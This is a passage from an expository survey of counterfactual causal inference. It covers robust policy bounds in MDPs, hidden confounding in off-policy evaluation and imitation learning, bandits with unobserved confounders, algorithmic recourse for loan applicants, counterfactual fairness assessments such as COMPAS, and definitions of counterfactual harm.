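This is a better test than the first because a robust policy based on estimates could have lost. The robust policy came close to the best possible score in every environment except Aircraft, which has more states and therefore less data for each transition. The remaining disadvantage of the Gumbel-max policies comes mainly from relying on one mechanism.

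The second paper's results also qualify the first paper's claim about speed. In the first paper, computing the bounds was between 4 and 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max calculation, with the largest gain in Frozen Lake. In the second, the Gumbel-max method was slightly faster in Frozen Lake, taking 2.0 seconds against 2.3 for the bounds. Computing the bounds was still much faster in Aircraft, taking 10 seconds against 293. In Sepsis, the Gumbel-max calculation was too slow to include.

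### Worst cases that mix several worlds

When the probabilities are exact, Oberst and Sontag's averaging result implies that every compatible mechanism gives the same average reward over all records, which is 333 in GridWorld. The method gives a range of 249 to 387 instead of this single value only because it chooses a separate worst case for each record.

The same thing happens between the steps of a single replay. Suppose an episode of the running example consists of two attempts. The agent takes action 0 both times, failing the first time and succeeding the second. How many successes would it have had with action 1 on both attempts?

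| Model | First attempt (action 0 failed) | Second attempt (action 0 succeeded) | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 20% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Independent | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Offset | 100% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Worst case at each step | 20% | 20% | 0.4 |

Without added assumptions, pessimistic value iteration uses the nested model for the first attempt and the offset model for the second, and gets 0.4. If the same mechanism governs both attempts, no model gives 0.4, because the three models and all their blends give 1.2.

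In the first paper, Lally and colleagues say that their intervals introduce no spurious models. They prove this one step at a time, showing that any set of counterfactual probabilities within the bounds for a step comes from some compatible model. They do not require the mechanism to be the same at the next step. In the second paper, they acknowledge that the bounds may allow combinations that correspond to no single causal model. They accept this because treating each step separately makes the worst case easy to compute.

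The guarantee remains valid because adding impossible models to the set can only lower the worst case. However, the method may reject a change that would have helped under every model that is actually possible. In the two-attempt example, switching both actions would achieve more successes than the agent did under every fixed mechanism, yet the calculation values it at less than half of what the agent achieved. The search can instead switch only the failed attempt and keep the successful one, which guarantees 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 successes.

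### The fewest changes that would have been enough

An investigator often wants to know the smallest change in past actions that would have led to a better outcome. Lally and colleagues define a minimal robust intervention as a policy that changes as few of the recorded actions as possible while raising the expected total reward to a chosen target in every admissible model. The policy can respond to the states that the replay reaches, but it must not exceed its limit on changes on any possible path.

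To find one, they add to pessimistic value iteration the limit on changes that Tsirtsis and colleagues used in their search. The value of a state then also depends on k, the number of changes still allowed. The answer is the smallest k for which the value of the initial state reaches the target. In the two-attempt example, one change is enough for any target above 1 and up to 1.2 successes. No number of changes can guarantee more than 1.2, so the method finds no intervention for a higher target.

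Lally and colleagues illustrate this with a GridWorld path that ended in the dangerous square, described as a fire. With one change allowed, the policy changes the second action and moves back towards the start. Most replays then avoid the fire, but none reaches the goal. With two changes allowed, the policy keeps the second action and changes the one that led into the fire. More than 60 per cent of replays then reach the goal, even in a model chosen to be unfavourable.

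The target therefore affects which action appears to be the mistake, as well as how many changes were needed. Someone who asks how the agent could have stayed out of the fire gets an early action, while someone who asks how it could have reached the goal gets a later one. Both answers are valid, so an incident report that names a single decisive error should specify the outcome it used for comparison. The target is also an average, so changes that meet it would not necessarily have worked every time. Close to 40 per cent of the replays with two changes may still have missed the goal.

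The method also works on successes, where it looks for the fewest changes that would have pulled the reward below the target even in the best case. The success depended on the actions that those changes replace. Lally and colleagues compare both versions with the philosophical notion of an actual cause, a smallest set of actions that would have altered the outcome if they had been changed while the others stayed the same. Identifying an actual cause requires knowing the true SCM and the noise on that occasion. Since neither is known, they settle for changes that work on average in every admissible model.

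Across 100 recorded paths in each environment, estimating the MDP from data made the interventions only slightly larger than exact probabilities would have. The Gumbel-max model often gave too few changes to reach the target in every model, particularly in the more reliable GridWorld and in Aircraft. Those changes would be enough if the Gumbel-max model were true, but an investigator who reported that one different action would have prevented a crash would be relying on that assumption.

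### What the guarantees leave out

All of these guarantees depend on a correct list of states. Lally and colleagues assume that the number of states is finite, that the record shows the full state at every step, and that the analyst knows which transitions are possible, even if their probabilities are uncertain. Their experiments use small simulations, two of them grids with 16 squares. A real patient's condition has no agreed list of states, and dividing it into more states leaves fewer records for each transition, which widens the intervals.

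The method also assumes no hidden confounders, and Lally and colleagues leave hidden confounding to future work. In their experiments the assumption holds by design, because the simulated agents chose their actions using only the recorded state. If hospital records omit something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, as in the earlier drug example, the intervals can miss the true probabilities while the stated confidence remains 90 per cent.

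## What if the record omits something the decision-maker knew?

So far, causal ambiguity has affected conclusions about single cases but not a policy's average reward, as long as the transition probabilities are correct. With a hidden confounder, the record does not determine those probabilities, so the average reward is also unidentified.

The operator in an earlier example could see the conditions before each attempt. The operator picked each action half the time and succeeded on 90 per cent of attempts with each. Suppose nobody has run any trials, so an analyst has only these records. How often would a machine succeed if it always took action 1?

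The operator's successes with action 1 make up 45 per cent of all attempts, and the machine would succeed on those too. On the half of attempts where the operator took action 0, nobody knows what action 1 would have done. If it would always have failed there, the machine's success rate is 45 per cent. If it would always have succeeded, the rate is 95 per cent. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. If the operator takes an action on a share q of attempts and succeeds on a share r of those, the success rate when someone imposes the action lies between

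qr and qr + (1 − q)

The range includes both the true rate of 60 per cent, which the trials revealed, and the misleading 90 per cent. More records of the same kind cannot narrow the range, because its width is the share of attempts on which the operator did something else. These bounds can also never show which of two actions is better, because both actions' ranges always contain q.

### Three evaluations that favoured a worse policy

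Oberst and Sontag designed their sepsis simulation to show how a hidden confounder can mislead people who evaluate a treatment policy. Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. A fifth of the patients have diabetes, which makes their glucose fluctuate more. The treatments are antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal, and is discharged only when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. Discharge counts as 1, death as −1, and remaining in hospital after 20 steps as 0.

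The treating policy had access to glucose and diabetes, and was the best possible one for the simulator except that it took a random action 5 per cent of the time. The researchers recorded 1,000 patients, removed those two variables, estimated an MDP from the rest and computed the best policy for that MDP. They treated any action not recorded in a given state as fatal, so the new policy used only treatments that the treating policy had tried there. They expected the new policy to be worse than the treating policy, because it came from limited data with two important variables missing.

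They then evaluated it in three ways:

- Weighted importance sampling averages the recorded outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen.
- Model-based evaluation simulates new patients with the estimated MDP.
- Counterfactual evaluation replays each recorded patient five times under the new policy, using the estimated MDP and the Gumbel-max mechanism.

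All three rated the new policy above the treating policy, but the new policy did worse when the researchers ran it on 1,000 fresh patients in the simulator.

To find out why, they sorted the recorded patients into nine groups by their actual outcome (death, discharge or neither) and the most common outcome in their five replays. A tenth of the patients had died but went home in most of their replays. The researchers took one of these patients and compared the replays with the full chart, which included the glucose readings that the model lacked. In all five replays, the new policy stopped treatment and the patient soon went home. The chart showed that the patient's glucose was dangerously low at several of the points where the policy would have stopped treatment.

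Abnormal glucose was fairly rare in the records, so stopping treatment when the other three vital signs were normal had usually led to discharge. The model reproduced this pattern for everyone. The treating policy probably strengthened the pattern, because it could take glucose into account before stopping treatment.

The replays helped the researchers choose which charts to read, and showed why the model favoured the new policy. Model-based evaluation could not have done this as easily, because its simulated patients have no charts. But the decisive evidence, the glucose reading, came from outside the model. Without it, the same replay would have looked like a missed chance to save a life.

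The replays could not correct the estimate because they used the model's wrong transition probabilities. Restoring glucose and diabetes would not have been enough, because 1,000 patients were too few for the larger model.

One response is to borrow data from elsewhere. *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi, 2020) used the same simulator to represent two hospitals, one with many records and one with few, whose proportions of diabetic patients were different and unknown. When the method samples noise for a replay at the second hospital, it sometimes uses the first hospital's transition probabilities instead of the local ones. It also keeps the new policy close to the one learned at the first hospital. The method improved performance by a factor of up to three, but it does not bound the remaining error. If both hospitals' records omit the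 same variable, the borrowed probabilities can be wrong too.

### Limiting the hidden influence

A sensitivity model limits how strongly the hidden information could have affected the recorded decisions. For example, an analyst might assume that, whatever the operator saw, the odds of choosing action 1 were never more than 2 to 1 in either direction. The operator would then have chosen action 1 on at least a third, and at most two thirds, of the attempts where it would fail. Recorded failures with action 1 make up 5 per cent of all attempts, so action 1 would fail on between 7.5 and 15 per cent of them. The same calculation with other limits gives these ranges:

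| Limit on the odds | Success rate if the machine always takes action 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no hidden influence) | 90% |
| 2 to 1 | 85 to 92.5% |
| 7 to 1 | 60 to 94% |
| No limit | 45 to 95% |

The limit of 2 to 1 gives a narrow range that excludes the true rate of 60 per cent. Action 1 would fail on 40 per cent of attempts, and the operator chose it on only one in eight of those attempts. Any limit below 7 to 1 is therefore too strict, but an analyst cannot tell this from the operator's records alone. The analyst can raise the limit until the conclusion changes, then ask whether a hidden influence that strong is plausible. To answer that, the analyst must know what the operator could see and how the operator used it.

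The difficulty grows with the number of decisions. Suppose a task requires ten successes in a row, each under fresh conditions. An analyst who relied on the 90 per cent figure would expect the machine to complete the task 35 per cent of the time, but at its true success rate it would complete only 0.6 per cent of such tasks. Even the range of 85 to 92.5 per cent for one attempt widens to 20 to 46 per cent for the whole task.

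Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) that if hidden information can affect every decision, even a small influence can produce an error that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They therefore derive bounds for the more favourable case where hidden information affects only one decision. This assumption might suit a patient whose first treatment depended on something a doctor noticed on arrival, but not the sepsis simulation, where the treating policy had access to glucose at every step.

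### Bounds for sequences of decisions

Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, set no limit on the hidden influence and extend Manski's bounds to MDPs. Suppose the policy under evaluation always takes action x in state s, and the recorded decision-maker took x there on a share q of occasions. The lowest possible value of the state is

V(s) = q [ r + γ Σ P(s′ | s, x) V(s′) ] + (1 − q) [ a + γ min V(s′) ]

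Here r is the average recorded reward after x, P(s′ | s, x) is the recorded frequency of each next state, a is the lowest possible reward, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The formula gives a lower bound by using the lowest reward and a move to the worst state when the decision-maker did something other than x. The upper bound uses the highest reward and the best state. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the bounds cannot be narrower without further assumptions.

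They tested the method on a grid where wind blows the agent off course. The recorded policy could sense the wind, but the policy under evaluation cannot, and the record omits the wind. With 50,000 recorded samples, standard methods gave wrong values, while the new bounds contained the true ones. Such bounds can be wide. For instance, if the recorded policy chose equally among the grid's five actions, the probability q of each action would be one fifth, and the worst case would receive four fifths of the weight at every step.

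An agent can also learn by maximising the lower bound. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies this approach to neural networks that learn Atari games from a skilled player's records. In its version of Pong, the skilled player sees the whole screen, but the learner cannot see the opponent. The skilled player tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look better in the records than they are. Standard learners failed to find an effective policy. The learner that maximised the lower bound learned to play into the corners, where the game's built-in opponent could not return the ball, and did about as well as the skilled player. The method outperformed the standard ones in all twelve games tested.

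This kind of caution favours actions the recorded player took often. Suppose the operator had taken action 0 on 70 per cent of attempts and still succeeded 90 per cent of the time with each action. The lower bounds would be 63 per cent for action 0 and 27 per cent for action 1. A worst-case learner would choose action 0 even if action 1 was better.

### Copying an expert who sees more

Imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's recorded behaviour, has the same problem. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two actions and a coin toss that only the expert sees. An action earns a reward of 1 if it differs from the coin and 0 otherwise, so the expert always earns 1. The records show only that the expert takes each action half the time, and an agent that copies those frequencies earns 0.5 on average.

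Ruan and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If hidden information can affect both rewards and next states, and every combination of states, actions and rewards can appear in the records, there is always an MDP compatible with those records in which no policy available to the learner matches the expert. The operator's records are an example with a single decision. In the worst case, each action succeeds on 45 per cent of attempts when imposed, so any mixture of the two does too, which is half the operator's rate.

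Ruan and colleagues offer algorithms for cases where hidden information affects only the rewards or only the next states. The algorithms look for a policy whose worst-case shortfall against the expert is zero or less. Such a policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert, but it may not exist. In the operator's problem, hidden information affects only the reward, yet every policy falls short of the expert in the worst case. In a driving experiment where only the expert knew about conditions such as a slippery road, their algorithm outperformed two standard imitation methods.

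### Recording an intention before overriding it

An agent can sometimes exploit hidden information without finding out what it is. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino with two slot machines. Without realising it, gamblers choose a machine according to whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The casino has noticed this and sets the chance of winning accordingly. The four combinations of drunk or sober and blinking or not blinking are equally common.

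| Situation | Natural choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15 per cent of the time. Inspectors who assign people to machines at random find that both machines pay out 30 per cent of the time, which is the legal minimum. Standard learning algorithms look for the machine with the higher average, so they find no difference and do no better than choosing at random. A gambler who always went against their inclination and played the other machine would win 45 per cent of the time.

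An experimenter can discover this by recording which machine each gambler was about to choose and then assigning each a machine at random. For a gambler who was about to play machine 1, the payout on machine 2 is a counterfactual, and the experiment measures it directly.

With two machines, subtraction gives the same answer. Machine 2 pays 30 per cent of the time when everyone is assigned at random. The half who naturally choose it win 15 per cent of the time, so the other half must win 45 per cent of the time when assigned to it. With three or more machines, subtraction gives only the average for everyone who would have chosen a different machine, so the experimenter has to record each person's intention.

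Unlike the gamblers, the operator in the running example should follow their own inclination. Combining the operator's records with the trials shows that action 1 succeeds on 90 per cent of the attempts where the operator intends to take it, but on only 30 per cent of the others. A machine that asked what the operator intended and then did it would succeed 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if it always took action 1. An intention helps only when it carries information that the record lacks, so recording a program's intended action adds nothing if its choices depend entirely on inputs already in its log.

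### Which counterfactuals can an experiment reach?

Raghavan and Bareinboim extend this method to experiments that change an action's effect on one thing but not on another. In one example, a user trying to stay within a daily limit decides each evening whether to open a social media platform on a phone or a computer. The platform may be exploiting her habits. She stays within the limit on 65 per cent of days if she follows her inclination, on 70 per cent if she ignores it, and on 75 per cent if she picks the better device for each inclination. She reaches 80 per cent by logging in on a randomly chosen device to see which adverts appear, then choosing a device based on the adverts and her original inclination. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that this strategy is the best possible for problems of this form.

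In their experiments, a case can physically go through each causal mechanism only once. From this they derive a test for whether an experimenter who fully controls every input could sample a counterfactual distribution. Sampling is impossible if the question requires the same variable to take its value under two different conditions in one case. The running example fails the test because it requires the outcome of the same attempt under both actions.

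The test left open whether data from these richer experiments could settle such questions indirectly. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove that the data cannot, unless the analyst adds assumptions beyond a causal graph. Without such assumptions, a counterfactual quantity can be identified from observations and experiments only if an experimenter could, in principle, sample it directly. Even someone who could record every intention and randomise every input could not say exactly how likely it is that action 1 would have succeeded on the attempt where action 0 failed.

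Data on intentions can still give useful bounds. Of the gamblers inclined towards machine 1, 85 per cent lose on it and 45 per cent would win on machine 2, so between 30 and 45 per cent would do both. If a gambler inclined towards machine 1 plays it and loses, the chance that machine 2 would have paid is therefore between 35 and 53 per cent.

Recording intentions is not always feasible. Someone has to learn the intended action before it takes effect and have permission to override it. That permission would be hard to justify with a sepsis patient. People might also change their intentions if they knew someone could overrule them. Raghavan and Bareinboim add that their methods require a causal graph, which the experimenter may not have.

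Where the method is feasible, bounds can be enough to make a decision. In an invented example from the 2026 paper, an addiction programme must decide who should receive counselling, which helps some participants and not others. The estimated average benefit of counselling everyone is between −1.3 and 1.6, so the programme cannot tell whether to do so. Separating participants by whether they would have received counselling anyway gives a benefit between 5.7 and 11.6 for those who would not have received it, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would. The programme should therefore counsel only the people who would otherwise have gone without, even though it cannot tell which of them counselling would help.

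## Can a person be told reliably why an automated decision went against them?

A rejected loan applicant may ask what they could have done to get the loan, and whether the lender would have decided differently if they had been of a different race or sex. Both are counterfactual questions, and the lender rarely has the causal model needed to answer them fully, though part of the answer doesn't require one.

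Suppose a lender's program subtracts each applicant's debt from their savings and approves the loan if the result is at least $6,000. An applicant has savings of $10,000 and debt of $10,000, so the program rejects the application. The lender can say with certainty that the program would have approved the same form with $16,000 in savings, because it can run the program on that form and check.

The applicant has to change their finances, not just the form, and a change in savings may also change their debt. Researchers use the term "algorithmic recourse" for advice on how to get a different decision. This advice requires a causal model because it depends on how one fact about a person's life affects another.

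### Two models, two pieces of advice

Suppose savings and debt vary equally widely among the lender's customers, follow normal distributions and have a correlation of −0.5. People with savings may borrow less, so that each extra $1,000 saved lowers debt by $500. Or debt payments may leave people less to save, so that each $1,000 of debt repaid raises savings by $500. Both models fit the lender's records equally well, because the correlation is the same whichever variable affects the other.

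| What the applicant does | Savings minus debt, if savings affect debt | Savings minus debt, if debt affects savings |
|---|---|---|
| Saves $4,000 more | $6,000 (approved) | $4,000 (rejected) |
| Repays $4,000 | $4,000 (rejected) | $6,000 (approved) |
| Saves $3,000 more and repays $3,000 | $6,000 (approved) | $6,000 (approved) |

The cheapest action under each model fails if the other model is true. Doing some of both actions costs $2,000 more but works under either model. If savings and debt don't affect each other and only reflect the applicant's income, both cheaper actions fail, but the combination still works. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives a mortgage example with the same structure.

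The lender could settle the direction with a randomised trial, by helping some customers to save and seeing whether their debts fell. However, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that knowing the direction of every effect is not enough to guarantee that advice will work for a particular person. In general, that guarantee requires the true structural equations, whatever the amount or type of data.

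Their proof uses a pair of SCMs like those in the earlier examples, which predict the same results for every experiment but different outcomes for an individual. In the loan example, a trial might show that saving $4,000 more lowers debt by $2,000 on average. This applicant's debt could still fall by more or less than that, or even rise. The theorem does not cover actions that have no further effects on the person's other characteristics. Saving and repaying fixed amounts is such an action, because the applicant sets both numbers that the program uses, so there is nothing left for a causal model to predict.

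### Advice that works most of the time

Karimi and colleagues offer two methods for recommending actions with a high chance of success. One assumes that each variable is an unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. It averages over the functions that fit the data and picks the least demanding action whose average score clears the approval threshold by a safety margin. The other makes no assumption about the equations. It estimates the average result of imposing the action on people who match the individual on every characteristic the action cannot affect, rather than the result for that individual. The average is an interventional probability, so the data identify it if the graph is right and there are no hidden confounders.

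The researchers tested both methods on a simulated loan process with seven variables, including education, income and savings, and compared them with the usual approach of fitting one model and assuming it is correct. The table shows how often the advice worked under the true equations for three kinds of program that might make the lending decision.

| Source of the advice | Linear classifier | Neural network | Random forest |
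|---|---|---|---|
| One linear model | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| One flexible model | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Average over additive-noise models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% |

With the linear classifier, the changes recommended by the single models were about as small as those in the best possible advice, so they were probably calculated to only just reach the threshold, with no room for error. Averaging over additive-noise models made the recommended changes about a sixth larger, and the method based on similar people made them about 50% larger.

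Each perfect score comes from 100 runs, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. The scores also depend on the assumption that the noise is additive. In a smaller test where it was not, the averaging method's advice worked 95 per cent of the time, while the advice based on similar people always worked.

Karimi and colleagues suggest choosing between the methods based on what the noise represents. If it consists of unrecorded facts about the applicant that will still hold at the next application, a counterfactual about this individual is the right target. If it reflects circumstances that will have changed by then, the interventional probability is more appropriate. A lender could also measure success directly by giving rejected applicants randomly chosen advice and recording who gets a loan next time. This would show how often each piece of advice works, but not which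 applicants it works for.

### When the direction of effects is unknown

Both methods require a known causal graph. Li and colleagues drop this requirement by fitting additive-noise models to every graph the analyst considers possible. They look for the least burdensome action that passes Karimi and colleagues' test under all the graphs or, in a relaxed version, under a chosen share of them.

They ran the method on a similar loan simulation, with 1,000 rejected applicants in each setting. The table shows how many of those applicants it could advise at all.

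| Can applicants change their savings directly? | Possible graphs | Advised, if advice must pass under every graph | Advised, if it must pass under at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 937 | 937 |
| Yes | 8 | 922 | 933 |
| No | 4 | 200 | 225 |
| No | 8 | 19 | 202 |

The ambiguity matters a great deal when applicants can only indirectly change what the program uses, and hardly at all when they can change it directly. For example, if the lender looked only at debt and the applicant could change only their savings, saving more would not help in the model where debt affects savings. No advice would then work under both models, even though saving more might in fact have been enough.

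Relaxing the requirement that advice pass under every possible graph can reduce the number of people it helps. In a test with a chain of 20 variables and 20 possible graphs, the method found advice that passed under every graph for 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251 of them. When advice had to pass under only 80 per cent of the graphs, the method advised 436 people, but the advice worked for just 184. All 436 recommendations had passed a second check in the fitted models. The relaxed rule lets advice fail under up to four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph was often among those.

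### Would the decision have been the same for a man?

Under a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. A lender can change the sex on a form and run the program again, but this is only a partial test. A woman might have had a different education or career if she had been a man, and the program may use those too.

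For this reason, the records often do not determine the answer. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, prove that the answer is unidentified whenever the description of the person includes a characteristic that sex affects and that affects the decision. They then derive bounds on the answer by giving each such characteristic the value that makes approval most likely, then the value that makes it least likely.

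Suppose a program approves 80 per cent of men with a degree, 50 per cent of men without one, and 48 per cent of women without one. Within each group, decisions differ because of information that neither sex nor education affects. If a woman without a degree had been a man, she might or might not have had a degree, so her chance of approval would have been between 50 and 80 per cent, which is 2 to 32 percentage points higher than it was.

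To reach a verdict, the analyst chooses a tolerance, such as 5 points in either direction. The program is fair to people with this record if the whole range lies within the tolerance, and unfair if the whole range lies outside it on one side. Here the range crosses the 5-point line, so the analyst can't tell whether the program is fair.

These bounds ignore how common degrees are. Suppose 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women have one, and nothing hidden affects both sex and education. These are the numbers from the running example, with a degree in place of success, so the probability that a woman without a degree would have had one as a man is between 20 and 100 per cent. Her chance of approval as a man would then have been between 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56 per cent and 80 per cent. The gap is therefore between 8 and 32 points, and the program is unfair. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and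 colleagues, 2019) uses all such information by listing every possible response and solving a linear program, as in the bounds for MDPs.

### Fairness bounds in practice

Wu, Zhang and Wu first tested their bounds on 100,000 artificial records for which they knew the truth. With a tolerance of 5 points, the bounds correctly identified unfairness in three of four groups. The range for the fourth, from −8 to 15 points, was too wide to settle whether that group was treated fairly, although the true gap of −4 points was within the tolerance. In the same test, a classifier designed to be fair under an assumed model with additive noise had a gap of 100 points for one group, the largest possible.

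The Adult dataset contains census records of people's sex, education, marital status and income, and researchers often treat a high income as the favourable decision. *PC-Fairness* divides these people into eight groups and uses a tolerance of 10 points. The earlier bounds show unfairness in three groups and fairness in one, but are too wide to decide the other four. The linear program narrows the range for one of those four from between 5 and 29 points to between 15 and 19, which shows unfairness because the whole range is above the tolerance. The other three remain undecided.

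Wu and colleagues also adjust a classifier's decisions until the whole range lies within the tolerance. On the Adult data, this reduced a standard classifier's accuracy from 77 to 69 per cent. A classifier that used only characteristics that sex cannot affect was also certain to be fair, but its accuracy was 67 per cent.

These bounds require a known causal graph. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) derive bounds for a graph in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. They show that the analyst only needs to consider each possible set of characteristics that sex affects, rather than every possible graph. But one arrow pointing the wrong way can put a characteristic in the wrong set and make the bounds invalid.

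A hidden confounder can have the same effect. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) predict law students' first-year grades from the parts of their earlier grades and admission test scores that race does not explain. These predictions are counterfactually fair if their model is right. They then suppose a hidden factor links those two parts, and calculate how much the prediction for a student could change with race.

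The unfairness rose noticeably once the assumed correlation moved away from zero, then stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9. The curve was similar for a survey of British health service staff. Kilbertus and colleagues report that the unfairness always stayed below that of two ordinary predictors. But they measured the ordinary predictors differently, by their distance from the fair predictor's output, so the comparison is of little use. Their worst case also covers only models with additive noise.

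Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, examine COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. In the graph that Rho and colleagues derive from the data and background knowledge, race has no effect on the score, and the two are related only through hidden common causes. COMPAS therefore counts as counterfactually fair with respect to race. This conclusion depends entirely on the graph, and a graph with an arrow from race to criminal record could reverse it. Rho and colleagues still argue that the gap is unfair.

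Their results for sex vary with the charge and the number of earlier offences. For a woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two earlier offences, the chance of a high score would have been 8 to 47 points higher had she been a man. For a woman charged with a felony who had more than two, it would have been 2 to 41 points lower. In the other two combinations, the range includes zero.

These ranges contain 95 per cent of the models the researchers sampled, weighted by assumptions they made in advance about the hidden factors. Different assumptions could change the ranges. Rho and colleagues note that the lowest and highest sampled values better approximate the worst case.

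### What does it mean to change someone's race?

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2018), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to asking whether a decision would have been different if the person had been white. She argues that race is a social category, and that a person's neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by the police are part of what belonging to it means. Race therefore cannot be switched while everything else about the person stays the same. If she is right, "the same person, but white" does not describe a definite alternative, and a range of answers is no more meaningful than a single one.

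One reply is to ask a narrower question, such as what a program does when someone changes the name or race on an application. That change is a definite act, and its effect is easy to measure. For wider questions, the analyst can specify which effects count. Rho and colleagues separate the direct effect of race on a score from effects that pass through something else, such as a criminal record, and from associations due to common causes. This makes the calculation definite, but it doesn't fully answer Kohler-Hausmann because it still treats race and criminal record as separate variables. Someone must also decide which effects are unjust, and they can't do that by causal analysis.

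The test can also miss obvious discrimination. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects a woman with bad credit because she is a woman, but the test doesn't detect this. If she had been a man, she would still have been rejected for her bad credit, and if she had had good credit, she would still have been rejected for being a woman.

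Urbaniak and colleagues get the intuitive answer by also considering cases where some facts are held fixed, such as her never having failed a credit check. Their method scores each possible reason against competing explanations, averaging over many such cases. It needs a complete causal model, and they acknowledge that many mechanisms may fit the same data. They contrast it with methods that use only data and a graph and report an interval. A single score is easier to put in a letter, but when the mechanism is not identified, the score partly reflects the analyst's initial assumptions.

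### What could the lender honestly say?

In the loan example, the lender could write: "We approve applicants whose savings exceed their debts by $6,000. Your savings and debts were equal. If you have saved $3,000 more and owe $3,000 less when you next apply, we will approve the loan. Saving $4,000 more may be enough if it also leads you to borrow less, but we cannot tell whether it would."

The promise in this letter concerns only the program, so the lender can keep it by leaving the program unchanged. The letter gives the cheaper option together with the condition it depends on. When there are too many models to describe in this way, Li and colleagues recommend stating the share of models under which the advice passes and identifying those under which it fails. The lender should not present that share as a chance of success, because in the 20-variable test, advice that passed under at least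 80 per cent of the graphs worked for only 42 per cent of people. If no action passes, the lender should tell the applicant.

The lender can rerun the application of the woman without a degree twice, once as a man without a degree and once as a man with one. If the program makes the same decision both times, that is the decision she would have received as a man, whichever causal model is true. If it approves only the man with a degree, the result depends on whether she would have had a degree as a man, and the probability of that is anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent. The lender could then tell her that she may have been refused because of her sex, but not whether she probably was.

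## Should an agent weigh harm that it cannot measure?

When nothing confounds the records, an agent that only wants to maximize successes can ignore the noise mechanism. The mechanism matters if the agent also cares whether its choice makes some people worse off. Suppose the agent treats a different patient on each attempt. Action 0 is the standard treatment, which cures 50 per cent of patients, and action 1 is a new treatment, which cures 60 per cent.

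Switching to the new treatment (action 1) helps the patients whom only action 1 would cure, who make up between 10 and 50 per cent of all patients. It harms those whom only action 0 would cure, who make up between 0 and 40 per cent. The share helped is always 10 percentage points larger than the share harmed.

If harming a patient counts the same as failing to help one, switching is worth +0.1 per patient in every model. If harm counts double, switching is worth 0.1 minus the share of patients harmed. That is +0.1 in the nested model, −0.1 in the independent model and −0.3 in the offset model, so the data no longer determine whether to switch.

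### Harm compared with what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action. For a given action, the expected harm is the average of

max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)

where both utilities come from the same noise. The expected benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in average utility between the two actions, so the data determine the difference even when they determine neither part.

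The analyst has to supply the default. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is an acquaintance, the natural default is that he gets no clubs, so she has not harmed him. If she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that he gets them, so she has harmed him.

The choice of default can also affect which treatment the agent favours. Suppose action 1 were already the standard treatment. Switching to action 0 would harm between 10 and 50 per cent of patients and help between 0 and 40 per cent. With harm counted double, the switch would be worth between −0.6 and −0.2, so every compatible model would favour keeping action 1. The cure rates are the same as before, but counting harm double gives an advantage to the treatment already in use.

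Beckers, Chockler and Halpern proposed a rival definition of harm that compares an action with every alternative. Richens and colleagues object that this definition can count a treatment as harmful even if no patient would have done better without it, because a different treatment would have saved some of the patients who died.

### The case for counting harm

Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the rest through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, but the first never kills anyone who would have lived untreated. The second does so to 10 per cent of patients, if the allergy is unrelated to a patient's natural ability to recover. They argue that doctors prefer the first treatment for this reason, and that an agent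 comparing only survival rates cannot tell the two apart.

They also prove that this problem can arise for any objective that scores only the circumstances, the action and the outcome. As long as there are a default and two other actions, each of which could turn out better than any of the others, some environment exists in which the objective permits needless harm, because an action with the highest score is more harmful than an alternative that is at least as good on average.

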